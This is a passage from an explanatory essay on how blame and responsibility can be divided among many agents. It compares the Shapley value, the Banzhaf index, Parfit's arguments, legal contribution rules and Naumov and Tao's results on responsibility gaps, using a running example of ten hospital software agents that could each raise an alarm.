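Marginal contribution applies the but-for test to each agent. In total, it assigns ten times the actual loss at m = 1 and nothing at higher thresholds. The Banzhaf index assigns 1.64 times the loss at m = 4 and only 2% of it at m = 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation in which four agents moved through a graph and at least m of them had to choose the lower path. Marginal contribution assigned too much blame at m = 1 and none at m = 2, where the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation assigned less as m rose. The Shapley value always assigned exactly the loss.

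Suppose the hospital fined each agent 100 times its blame, and one agent knew that the other nine would stay silent. It could avoid the fine under any of these rules by raising the alarm, at a cost of 10. Under marginal contribution, it has a strong reason to do so at m = 1, where the fine is 100, and no reason at any higher threshold. Under the Shapley value, the fine is 10 at every threshold, so the agent breaks even by raising the alarm, and with eleven agents it would rather pay the fine. Under the Banzhaf index, the fine exceeds the cost of an alarm only at thresholds from four to seven.

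A less obvious defect of the Shapley value as an incentive is that it can raise an agent's blame when the agent switches to a policy that makes the group do at least as well, with the other agents' policies unchanged. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a rule that never does this performance-monotonic, and they prove that no such rule can also satisfy Efficiency, Symmetry and Invariance. Invariance means that an agent gets no blame if it could not have added to any group's recovery.

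The proof uses a two-agent game that is easy to apply to the hospital. Each agent can stay silent, raise an alarm that saves all the records, or copy 45% of them to safety. Copying locks the job, so no alarm can stop it afterwards. Agent 2 stays silent.

If agent 1 stays silent too, the loss is 100. Either agent could have prevented all of it, so each gets 50 of the blame. If agent 1 copies the records instead, the loss falls to 55. Nothing agent 2 could have done would then have helped, so by Invariance it gets no blame, and by Efficiency agent 1 gets all 55. Agent 1's blame therefore rises from 50 to 55 even though it reduced the loss by almost half.

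This judgement has some merit, because agent 1 did take away its colleague's chance to save the rest, but penalising agent 1 for it teaches it to stay silent. The problem also appeared in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid of hazards and a second could override it for a small penalty. The second agent used a model of the first to decide when to intervene. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the second agent's blame was lowest when that model was accurate. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are equal for two agents, its blame was lower when the model was wrong.

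Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. It never assigns more blame than the loss, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares two policies only if the same agents could make a difference under both. But it leaves part of the loss unassigned. At m = 10 it leaves out nearly all of the loss, so agents that all had to act would receive little blame for staying silent.

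Another possible requirement is that everyone should have some way to stay blameless. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) lists this as an axiom, "No Unavoidable Backward Responsibility", under which every group must have a strategy that guarantees it no responsibility for the outcome. In the alarm example, the Shapley value meets this condition because an agent that raises the alarm gets no blame whatever the others do. The Shapley value fails the condition when exactly one of two agents has to restart a server, which stays down if neither or both try. In both cases, either agent could have prevented the loss by choosing differently, so each gets half the blame. An agent that cannot see the other's choice therefore cannot be sure of avoiding blame.

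All five rules need the agents' policies as inputs, which are seldom clear from a log. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that uncertainty should never lead to more blame than full knowledge would, a requirement they name after the jurist William Blackstone. In their simulations, using the best single estimate of each policy usually violated this requirement. Giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence satisfies it but lowers the penalties for bad conduct. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality were the most sensitive to uncertainty and assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small.

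None of the rules accounts for duties. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, one driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the resulting crash in any other way. The second driver could probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. An approach based only on consequences assigns more blame to the second driver. In the hospital, an agent appointed as monitor would get the same Shapley share as its nine colleagues, since all ten could have done the same thing.

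### Recent work on AI agents

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to games in which acts have uncertain effects. In one example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had tried to brake, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.6, and both with probability 0.12.

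Braking by the first vehicle would have lowered the risk of a crash by 0.8 if the second did not brake, and by 0.48 if it did. The average, 0.64, is the first vehicle's degree of responsibility. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24, so the vehicle better able to stop is more responsible. The two degrees add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided, and neither is responsible for the remaining 0.12.

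Mu and Najib also consider agents that take their own responsibility into account, maximising their payoff minus a weight multiplied by their degree of responsibility. This is close to the premise that agents count only their share of a harm, and in the hospital it makes them less likely to act, as feared. If the weight equals the harm, 100, and one alarm is enough to save the records, five agents in a symmetric equilibrium would lose them 42% of the time, compared with 5.6% if each counted the whole harm. With ten or more agents, nobody would act. A designer could prevent this by multiplying the weight by the number of agents, which cancels the division that Efficiency requires.

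Developers also use these ideas to train teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value to distribute credit only when the team succeeds, and argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. That is true of an agent that joins after the work is done, but the Shapley value averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, so if two agents raise the alarm when one was enough, each gets half the credit.

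The full calculation takes too long with many agents, so *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) instead removes one agent at a time and measures how much the team's reward falls. This amounts to marginal contribution, so both agents in the duplicate case would get no credit. It is also a poor way to detect omissions, because removing an agent that stayed silent doesn't change the result. The agent gets no credit whether it could have saved every record or had no way to help. To tell these cases apart, the trainer would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had raised the alarm.

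## Whether responsibility must be divided at all

The Shapley value divides a group's blame because the Efficiency axiom requires the members' shares to add up to the group's total. This requirement suits a trainer with one reward to distribute, but it needs an argument when applied to moral responsibility, because it is not obvious why an agent that let a harm happen should be less responsible because a colleague also let it happen.

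### The miners and the lift

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the Share-of-the-Total View, which holds that each person who helps to produce an outcome produces an equal part of it. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise the lift. Five people are available, but one of them could instead save ten others single-handedly. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is twenty miners. Twenty is more than ten, so on this view the fifth person should join. Ten people would then die needlessly, since the other four would have saved the miners anyway.

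The view can be repaired by subtracting from each person's share whatever their joining takes away from the others' shares. Four rescuers would have had shares of 25 each. The fifth lowers each of these by 5, a total of 20, which cancels the fifth's own share of 20. The fifth person then contributes nothing by joining, so saving the ten is better.

In Parfit's second case there are only four possible rescuers, all four are needed to save the hundred miners, and one of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. That person's share of the joint rescue would be only 25, so the repaired view implies that they should save the fifty and let the hundred die. A further repair also counts what a person's joining adds to the others' shares. Without the fourth rescuer, the other three save nobody, so joining raises their combined shares by 75 and brings the fourth's contribution to 100. The same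 is true of the other three, so each rescuer now counts as saving all the miners, and the view no longer divides the benefit among them. Parfit concludes that one should simply choose the act whose consequence is that people benefit most.

This rule measures an act by the difference it makes, so it has the same trouble with overdetermination as the but-for test. If X and Y shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shot makes a difference. Parfit therefore adds that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He counts as the people who together cause a harm the smallest group whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't needed, so he is not in the group.

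In the hospital case with m = 4 and no alarms, any four silent agents form such a group. There are 210 of these groups, and they are the same sets that Halpern's revised definition counts as causes of the deletion. Every agent belongs to some of them, and nothing in Parfit's claim implies that an agent does only a quarter of a wrong.

Parfit sees that there may be no single smallest group, as when five people stand on the platform and any four would have been enough. He handles such cases by considering what people know or have reason to believe. Someone who believes that a group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. That works for the platform, where everyone can count the others. But ten agents that cannot see each other can again use the excuse that someone else will act, which is only as justified as the belief it rests on.

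*Reasons and Persons* also rejects the excuse that a very small chance of making a difference can be ignored. Parfit puts a voter's chance of deciding a US presidential election at one in a hundred million in a large marginal state. With two hundred million Americans affected, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the cost of voting. The same reasoning is less helpful in the hospital case when all ten alarms are necessary. At p = 0.2, an agent's chance of being pivotal is about one in two million, so an alarm that costs 10 is worth raising only if the harm exceeds about 20 million. With a harm of 100, the agent's silence is wrong only under the claim about sets of acts.

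*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes two critics of that claim. Frank Jackson denies that it is a mistake for consequentialists to consider only the effects of single acts. Eggleston agrees with Parfit that it is a mistake, but thinks that Parfit's correction makes mere participation morally important, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. In the first rescue, for example, a fifth person who joins becomes one of five who together save a hundred lives. If taking part counts in favour of an act, that person has some reason to join them and abandon the other ten. Parfit can answer that a group of five is too large, but he then needs the rule about group size to keep participation from counting where it makes no difference.

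### The pie fallacy

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that nobody's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. Talk of sharing suggests a pie of fixed size, from which each person gets a smaller slice as more people become involved. Some philosophers now call the mistake of thinking about responsibility this way the "pie fallacy".

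Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead. In a second version, another assassin's bullet hits the man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The first assassin has done the same thing with the same intention, and his bullet was still enough to kill. It is hard to see why the second shot should halve his responsibility.

The matter is less clear if the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thought the first assassin was fully responsible here too, because every shot depends on other conditions, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and the second bullet is just one more of them. One could reply that the second bullet is a cause of the death, while the missing vest is part of the background. On this view, the first shot only partly caused the death, so the first assassin is less responsible than if he had killed the man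 alone. This reply doesn't assume that a fixed amount of responsibility must be divided among agents, since the first assassin would be just as responsible if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by itself, leaving nobody to bear the rest.

Cases with intervening agents are similar. A bomber lights a fuse, which fizzles out, and a passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his own fuse had worked. He also seems less responsible if lightning relights the fuse. Since lightning cannot bear responsibility, his responsibility seems to shrink without anyone else taking on part of it.

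The ordinary victim corresponds to one extreme of the alarm case, m = 10, and the hardy victim to the other, m = 1, just as the dry and wet forests do.

| | One silence enough (m = 10) | All ten silences necessary (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman's view | full | full |
| View that joint causes are partial | full | about a tenth |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/10 | 1 |

The second view and the degree of responsibility give opposite results. The team experiments that were a problem for the degree of responsibility favor the second view, because participants held a failing member more responsible when the team could succeed only if every member did. But the figure of a tenth depends on treating all ten silences as causes. If the other nine programs were billing software with no duty to report anything, their silence would be normal and would count as a background condition. The remaining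 agent's silence would then be enough to lose the records, and that agent would be fully responsible.

Chockler and Halpern have been accused of the pie fallacy because their measure makes a voter less responsible for a 9–0 result than for a 5–4 one. The charge is only half right, since an agent's degree of responsibility can fall because of what other agents did, but the degrees have no fixed total.

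*From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) calls it natural to think that a group member's moral responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution, and names this view the "dilution principle". This principle does not imply that responsibility has a fixed total to divide either, unless causal contributions themselves have one, and the case of the first pair of assassins suggests that they need not.

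### Who pays

Compensation does have to be divided. If the lost records cost the hospital 100, it should not recover more than 100, however many agents were at fault. Suppose ten companies each operate one of the agents and each is legally liable for the whole loss. Charging each of them in full would bring the hospital 1,000, so somebody has to decide how much each company finally pays, and the amounts have to add up to 100. The same is true of any other sanction of limited size, such as a fixed fine for the group.

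The strongest argument for dividing responsibility has a version that applies to punishment. If full blame means a full penalty, the total penalty for one lost database grows with the number of agents that could have saved it. Ten people could be fired over a lapse that would have led to one firing if only one employee had been involved. None of the ten can complain of a harsher penalty than they would have deserved alone. But a penalty also affects families, colleagues and the service itself, and these effects add up.

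Criminal law mostly accepts that total responsibility can be greater when more people are responsible. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) quotes a British statute of 1861 under which a person who helps with an offence can be tried and punished as a principal offender. Punishing the helper does not reduce the principal's sentence.

Civil law can hold each defendant responsible for the whole loss through joint and several liability. The victim can collect full compensation from any defendant, but only once. A defendant who has paid more than their share can then claim contribution from the others. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows a court to set each contribution at an amount that is just and equitable given how far that person was responsible for the damage.

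Suppose the hospital sues one of the ten companies and collects 100. If the court divides the loss equally, that company can claim 10 from each of the other nine. If three of those nine are bankrupt, it recovers only 60 and bears 40 itself, unless the court spreads the shortfall over the seven companies that can pay, so that each bears about 14. If each company had owed only a tenth from the start, the hospital would have been short by 30. The rule places the risk of bankruptcy on those who were at fault, which is easier to justify if each was responsible for the whole loss rather than a tenth of it. Its weakness is that a rich defendant whose fault was slight can end up paying for almost everyone.

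A party can also have to pay for a harm without being responsible for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Joel Feinberg's four arrangements for group liability, one of which makes a whole group liable even though some members are not at fault. Ten companies could agree to such an arrangement by paying into a common insurance fund. A company's payment would then not be evidence of how its agent behaved.

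The formal measures fit different stages of a lawsuit. At m = 1, Chockler and Halpern's degree of 1 for each silent agent matches liability for the whole loss. At m = 10 the degree falls to 1/10 and no longer matches, since any one of the silences would have been enough to lose the records. A defendant could hardly claim to owe the hospital less because nine others also stayed silent. Their measure is therefore a poor guide to how much each defendant should owe at this first stage.

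Friedenberg and Halpern expect formal accounts of moral responsibility to be necessary for legal purposes as well as for designing machines. Their Shapley shares look more suitable for contribution, since they divide a total, but that total is the group's blameworthiness, which is usually smaller than the loss. In the lake example, the hundred fishermen's shares add up to 0.73, so a court that used them directly would leave the victims with 27% of the loss. To cover the whole loss, the court would have to scale the shares up, and if the fishermen had no common language, the shares would be close to zero before scaling.

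### A duty to organise

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals, such as strangers in a train carriage, can be morally responsible for failing to act together. The fishermen without a common language raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* includes random collections among the kinds of group philosophers still disagree about. One can say that a committee decided badly because it has a procedure for reaching decisions, which strangers on a train lack.

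Held argued that an unorganized collection of people can be responsible if any reasonable person would see what it had to do. If that was unclear, the collection can instead be responsible for not forming a group that could decide. One objection is that a collection that cannot decide anything cannot have a duty, but the duty can fall on its members, who can each call out, propose a plan, or follow someone else's sensible plan.

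Parfit holds that it is not enough for each person to do the best act available given what others do. Each should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better. He considers two people who each choose between options 1 and 2. The outcome is best if both choose 2, second best if both choose 1, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose 1, each has done the best act available given what the other did, because neither could have improved the outcome alone. But if one of them could have persuaded the other to switch, Parfit holds that they should have done so.

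The hospital's agents have a good deal to gain from organising when m = 4. If each of the ten acts independently with probability 0.2, the records are lost about 88% of the time, and the expected total loss is about 108, including the two alarms the agents raise on average. If four agents agreed to act, the total would fall to 40. An agent that cares about the total and can bring about that agreement should therefore be willing to accept a further loss of up to 68 to do so.

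Being able to organise the others can also change an agent's degree of responsibility. Suppose any agent could have sent a message that all the others would have followed. At m = 4, each agent's failure to raise its own alarm has degree 1/4. But a single message would have saved the records, so each agent's failure to send one has degree 1, however many agents there are. An agent that cites only its small part in the silence overlooks its more important omission, which was not sending the message.

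This doesn't remove the temptation to leave things to others. Parfit notes that everyone benefits from a political solution to a group's problem, whether or not they helped achieve it. Sending the message is another volunteer's dilemma, but only one agent has to volunteer, and total silence is no longer an equilibrium as long as sending the message is a smaller burden than the harm.

Agents who have no way to communicate during an incident cannot have a duty to do so. Any failure to organise then lies with whoever could have provided a channel beforehand. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, prosecutors charged several of the company's employees with manslaughter. The case collapsed, largely because prosecutors could not show that the risk had been obvious to the defendants. Poor communication inside the company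 helped the defence, because it had kept news of earlier open-door incidents from spreading. People who could have improved that communication can still be morally responsible for what followed from leaving it as it was.

### Measures with no fixed total

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a "degree of causation" for cases in which several agents bring about an outcome. They start from the NESS test, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose a man eats poisoned mushrooms and drinks poisoned wine, and either would have killed him. Eating the mushrooms passes the test because eating them and their being poisoned were together sufficient for his death, and that set would not be sufficient without the eating. To find each agent's degree of causation, Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets for which the agent is necessary and divide by the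 sum of these counts for all agents, so the degrees add up to 1.

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, accept the test but reject that last step. Suppose three people all vote yes. Each gets a third of the responsibility whether the motion needed two votes or all three. They think a voter is clearly more responsible if the motion needed all three, because that voter could have stopped it alone.

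Dividing by the total can also reward bad conduct. In an example adapted from voting, seven firms dump 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 units of a toxin into a river, and 11 units are enough to kill the fish. The largest polluter's share is 11/23, or 47.8%. If it takes over one of the small firms and dumps that firm's unit too, its share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%, so it would pay less of a fixed fine for dumping more. This happens because the takeover makes each remaining small firm necessary for a larger proportion of the sufficient sets, which increases the total by which each firm's score is divided.

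They replace the relative measure with an absolute one based on James Coleman's "power to prevent action":

$$\text{responsibility of } v = \frac{\text{number of sufficient sets for which } v \text{ is necessary}}{\text{number of sufficient sets}}.$$

When all three people vote yes, each has a responsibility of 1 if the motion needed three votes and 1/2 if it needed two. The largest polluter has a responsibility of 1 both before and after the takeover, because the fish survive without its toxin. Felsenthal and Machover concede that an authority with a fixed reward or penalty to distribute may still need relative shares, and they expect the paradoxes to return in that case.

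Their measure applies to the ten agents if each silence counts as a vote for the deletion. The sufficient sets are then the sets of at least n − m + 1 agents. When m = 4, these are the 176 sets of seven or more agents. Each agent is necessary in 84 of them, so each silent agent's responsibility is 84/176, or about 0.48.

Jobst Heitzig and Sarah Hiller give up fixed totals for a different reason in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*. If two people shoot a third at the same time, the legal idea of complicity suggests that each is more than half as responsible as a lone killer. If their individual degrees were added together, the pair would then be more than 100% responsible. Heitzig and Hiller prefer to let the degrees of individuals and groups overlap, and define four measures, each in a backward-looking and a forward-looking form.

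Heitzig and Hiller's third measure is based on the risk that an agent took. For each combination of choices the others might have made, it calculates how much the agent's choice raised the lowest probability of harm that the agent could still have achieved. The agent's backward responsibility is the largest of these increases. The fourth measure, negligence, subtracts the risk that the agent could not have avoided. Neither measure uses the agent's beliefs about how likely the others were to act, because Heitzig and Hiller hold that there is no reasonable basis for assigning probabilities to other people's free choices.

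For any m from 1 to 10, exactly m − 1 of the other nine agents might have raised the alarm, in which case the tenth agent's silence would have raised the probability of the deletion from 0 to 1. Every silent agent therefore has a backward responsibility of 1 for the risk it took. Its negligence is also 1, because raising the alarm would have carried no risk of causing the deletion. The group, treated as one agent that chose all ten silences, also has a responsibility of 1.

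| Alarms needed (m) | Degree of responsibility | Braham and van Hees | Felsenthal and Machover | Heitzig and Hiller (risk or negligence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |

Only Braham and van Hees's degree falls when more silent agents join and m stays the same. Felsenthal and Machover's measure can even rise. At m = 2, it gives each silent agent a responsibility of 1/3 in a group of two, 0.82 in a group of ten and 0.98 in a group of a hundred. A silent agent is pivotal when exactly one other agent has raised the alarm, and the measure treats all combinations of silence and alarms that lead to the deletion as equally likely. With a hundred agents, there are a hundred combinations in which exactly one raises the alarm and only one in which none does. The assumption of equal likelihood is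 meant for cases where nobody knows anything about the voters. The hospital has little reason to assume this, because it has records of earlier incidents.

Heitzig and Hiller's measures have the opposite fault of hardly distinguishing between cases. They give a score of 1 both to an agent whose silence was certain to matter and to an agent with a one-in-two-million chance of being pivotal. A silent agent still scores 1 if a colleague raises the alarm and the records survive, because the score depends on the risk and not on the outcome. That may be the right judgement of a careless agent, but it can't be the basis of a claim for damages when the records survive, because there is no loss to compensate.

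Every option can also be risky, as with the server that exactly one of two agents has to restart. Both agents are then fully responsible under the risk measure whatever they do, but have zero responsibility under the negligence measure, even if the server stays down. Heitzig and Hiller acknowledge that none of their measures is clearly the best.

They don't rule out fractions altogether. In one voting rule they study, one randomly drawn ballot decides the election, so each of N voters controls exactly 1/N of the probability, and a vote for a bad option has a responsibility of 1/N. The same would be true at the hospital if its system acted only on an alarm from one randomly chosen agent. Each silent agent's responsibility would then be 1/10, because its alarm would have had a one-in-ten chance of saving the records.

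If the agents measured the harm with Heitzig and Hiller's forward-looking risk measure, each would count the full harm of the deletion before deciding, compare 100 with 10, and raise the alarm. This would work in a group of any size, and the records would be safe at every threshold. But when one alarm is enough, the rest would be wasted, as they are when copies of one model all act.

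## Decision procedures that leave one agent responsible

By deciding beforehand which agent has to act, the hospital could avoid wasted alarms and know which agent to hold responsible if the records were lost. Pavel Naumov, Jia Tao and Junli Jiang have worked out which decision procedures always leave exactly one agent responsible.

### Responsible or not

Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible for a harm if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. They base this on the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this principle its usual wording in a 1969 paper that argued against it.

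Responsibility in this sense has no degrees, so diffusion means only that more than one agent is responsible. When m = 1 and ten agents stay silent, all ten are responsible.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates diffusion with an example from Halpern. Two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do.

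| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A pollutes** | fish die | fish live |
| **Factory A does not pollute** | fish live | fish live |

If both pollute, each could have saved the fish by itself, so both are responsible. This is the alarm case with n = 2 and m = 1, and Chockler and Halpern also give each factory a degree of 1.

Another of Jiang and Naumov's examples shows how much this kind of responsibility can differ from fault. Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision at that point, but the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. By their definition, only the uncle is responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. They start from the principle that a person is responsible *only if* they could have done otherwise.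 Their definition also makes this sufficient for responsibility, which is a much stronger claim.

### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao's theorem about diffusion covers procedures in which agents act one at a time and can see every earlier move. Such a procedure is a tree in which each branching point belongs to one agent, the branches are that agent's options, and each path ends in an outcome. Agents can be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a procedure avoids diffusion only if no path ends with more than one responsible agent.

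An agent is a *dictator at a branching point* if it can guarantee any outcome still possible from there, whatever the others do. It is simply a *dictator* if this is true at the start. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path passes through a point at which some agent is a dictator. Different paths can have different dictators, and the procedure doesn't have to include a vote.

Every procedure without diffusion of responsibility is provably an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

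To prove this, Naumov and Tao first shrink the tree as far as possible without changing what each agent can guarantee. For example, they merge consecutive choices by the same agent and remove choices with only one option. They then show that two features of the smaller tree would lead to diffusion:

- **An agent can either end the procedure or pass the decision on.** Suppose A can end it with outcome Y. If A passes it on, some other agent B will at some point make a final choice that includes an outcome Z different from Y. If B chooses Z, A could have prevented it by ending the procedure, and B could have prevented it by choosing differently. Both are responsible.
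- **Some final choice does not include every outcome.** Then, at some earlier point, A can choose between a branch where Y is possible and one where it is not. If A takes the branch where Y is possible and B makes the final choice of Y, each of them could have prevented it.

A tree without diffusion has neither feature, so whoever makes the final choice on any path can bring about any outcome and is therefore a dictator at that point.

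With two agents, the procedure can be treated as a game won by the first to become a dictator, meaning an agent who controls the outcome. In a finite game of this kind, one agent always has a winning strategy. That agent can be sure of becoming a dictator, so it controls the outcome from the start.

The hospital could satisfy the theorem with three agents. Agent 1 must choose agent 2 or agent 3 as operator, and the operator alone decides whether to halt the job. Agent 1 can't guarantee either outcome but the operator can, so only the operator is responsible if the records are lost.

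Small changes to this procedure reintroduce diffusion of responsibility. If agent 1 can also choose itself, it is a dictator from the start. If it chooses agent 2 and agent 2 lets the job run, both are responsible, because agent 1 could have kept the decision and halted the job. The procedure is still an elected dictatorship, so elected dictatorships do not always prevent diffusion. The same is true of the US veto rule, under which Congress can force either outcome but shares responsibility with the President if it fails to override a veto. The earlier Articles of Confederation avoided this by having no president and leaving Congress in sole control.

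Suppose instead that agent 1 can fail to choose anyone, in which case the job keeps running. If that happens, agent 1 is not responsible for the loss, because it could not have guaranteed that an operator would halt the job. Agents 2 and 3 never had a chance to act, so nobody is responsible for the lost records.

### Responsibility gaps

An outcome for which no single agent is responsible is a *responsibility gap*. Some writers also use the term for a separate problem, harms caused by machines that cannot bear moral responsibility. Naumov and Tao observe that a majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. With three or more voters, however, it does so by never making anyone responsible, because no voter can guarantee a result.

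*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of launching American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped it. If the President authorises a launch and one officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither officer could have guaranteed that the other would turn the key.

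The hospital has the same asymmetry. At m = 10, nobody is responsible for losing the records, but if all ten agents raise the alarm, all ten are responsible for saving them. At m = 1, all ten are responsible for losing the records. If two of them raise the alarm, nobody is responsible for saving the records, because no agent alone could have stopped them from being saved.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes and no hidden information has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The result covers procedures in which agents may act at the same time. In one of their examples, a dean can either decide a matter or hand it to a committee of three. The committee members are never responsible. Handing the matter over is the dean's own choice, so the dean is always responsible.

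The theorem requires somebody to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A hospital that only wants somebody to be responsible when records are lost already has that at m = 1, without a dictator. The theorem also fails when there are three possible outcomes, because one agent may be able to rule out any one of them without being able to guarantee any of them.

Hidden information can also leave a gap. If Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob picks one, Bob could have picked the other, but he did not know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore count an agent as responsible for an outcome only if the agent knew how to prevent it. Appointing an operator that knows how to bring about either outcome still rules out gaps, but it is no longer the only way to do so. An operator that has to guess which of two jobs is faulty would leave a gap.

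### Making the agents decide in order

Jiang and Naumov study procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier choices. They ask only who is responsible when something goes wrong. In a contrasting example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. They choose their costumes independently, nobody matches, and the team is disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for the disqualification.

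The order of choices determines whether closing the responsibility gap also spreads responsibility among several agents. If Ann chooses before the two men, each man could match her, so both men are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, only she is responsible, because she can always match one of them.

Sometimes no order of decisions leaves one agent responsible. In many US states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor cannot grant clemency. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, so nobody is responsible. The same problem arises if the governor decides first. Ordering the decisions also cannot remove diffusion that already exists when agents act at the same time, as with the two factories, because each agent still has the strategy that could have prevented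 the harm.

The hospital case with m = 2 is a larger version of the clemency case. If ten agents decide in order and all stay silent, nobody is responsible. If only agent 4 raises the alarm, agents 5 to 10 are all responsible, because each could have raised the second alarm needed. One agent doing the right thing therefore increases the number of responsible agents from zero to six. This happens because the definition does not take into account whether an agent could reasonably rely on its colleagues. When everyone stays silent, the ninth agent had good reason to expect the tenth to follow if it raised the alarm, but it is not responsible because it could not have been certain.

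One reply is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself. The clemency board is, because if it had supported the petition, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the execution. At m = 2, agents 1 to 9 could each have prevented the gap by raising the alarm, so nine agents are responsible for nobody being responsible for the loss. At m = 3, nobody is responsible for the gap either. According to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a gap often means that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and a gap in responsibility for that gap often means that the leadership never gave managers the means to do so. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) proves that a procedure with at most d agents has no gap at level d, so this regress ends.

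Jiang and Naumov's lemmas also describe the procedures that avoid both defects. In these procedures, the first agent who can guarantee that the harm will not occur must make a choice that settles the outcome, whatever later agents do. Otherwise a later agent could be responsible too. If no agent on a path has this power, the path must end without harm. Jiang and Naumov stress that such procedures are plentiful and far from trivial, which is true because earlier agents can influence who gets to decide, even though only one agent decides that a harm will occur.

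Checking a procedure for these defects can be very difficult. Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 combinations of choices, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰, so Jiang and Naumov describe the rules with a logical formula instead of a full table. Checking that there is no diffusion is then Π₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that asks whether, for every setting of some yes-or-no variables, some setting of the others makes a formula true. Checking that there are no gaps is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every". Surprisingly, checking for the absence of both is only Π₂-complete. These are worst-case results. When the alarms are identical and the threshold is fixed, as in the hospital, counting is enough to check for the defects.

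### Tasks assigned in advance

Alechina and colleagues start from a plan that the agents have agreed to, instead of from everything the agents could do. The plan lists the tasks, assigns each one to an agent and specifies any necessary order. For each task, the causal model has a variable for whether earlier tasks have made it possible, one for whether its agent intends to do it, and one for whether the agent does it:

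$$\text{performed} = \text{enabled} \wedge \text{intended}.$$

They trace a plan's failure only to missing intentions. An agent's degree of responsibility is again its share of a cause, as with the road contractor who accounted for two of the three failures.

Suppose one alarm is enough, and the hospital's plan has agent 1 inspect each new job and agent 2 raise the alarm when agent 1 reports a fault. Agent 1 reports the faulty job, but agent 2 does nothing. Agent 2's task was enabled but agent 2 did not perform it, so the missing intention was agent 2's. Agent 2 therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and agent 1 has 0. The other eight agents also have 0 because the plan gives them no task, even if each had a working alarm. By Naumov and Tao's test, all ten would be responsible.

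If agent 1 skips the inspection instead, nobody can tell what agent 2 would have done, as with the cable layer. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which gives agent 1 a degree of responsibility of 1. If past incidents indicate a 10% chance that agent 2 would have ignored a report, agent 1's degree of blame is 0.95 and agent 2's is 0.05, because each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the case where agent 2 would have ignored it.

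A plan can also close a responsibility gap. Suppose m = 4 and the plan tells agents 1 to 4 to raise the alarm at the same moment, but agent 4 does not. Agent 4 could not have been sure that the other three would act, so nobody is responsible by Naumov and Tao's test. In the team-plan model, agent 4 has a degree of 1 because only its alarm was missing. If agents 3 and 4 both stay silent, each has a degree of 1/2. Even with assigned tasks, one agent's failure can therefore lower another's degree when the plan needs both.

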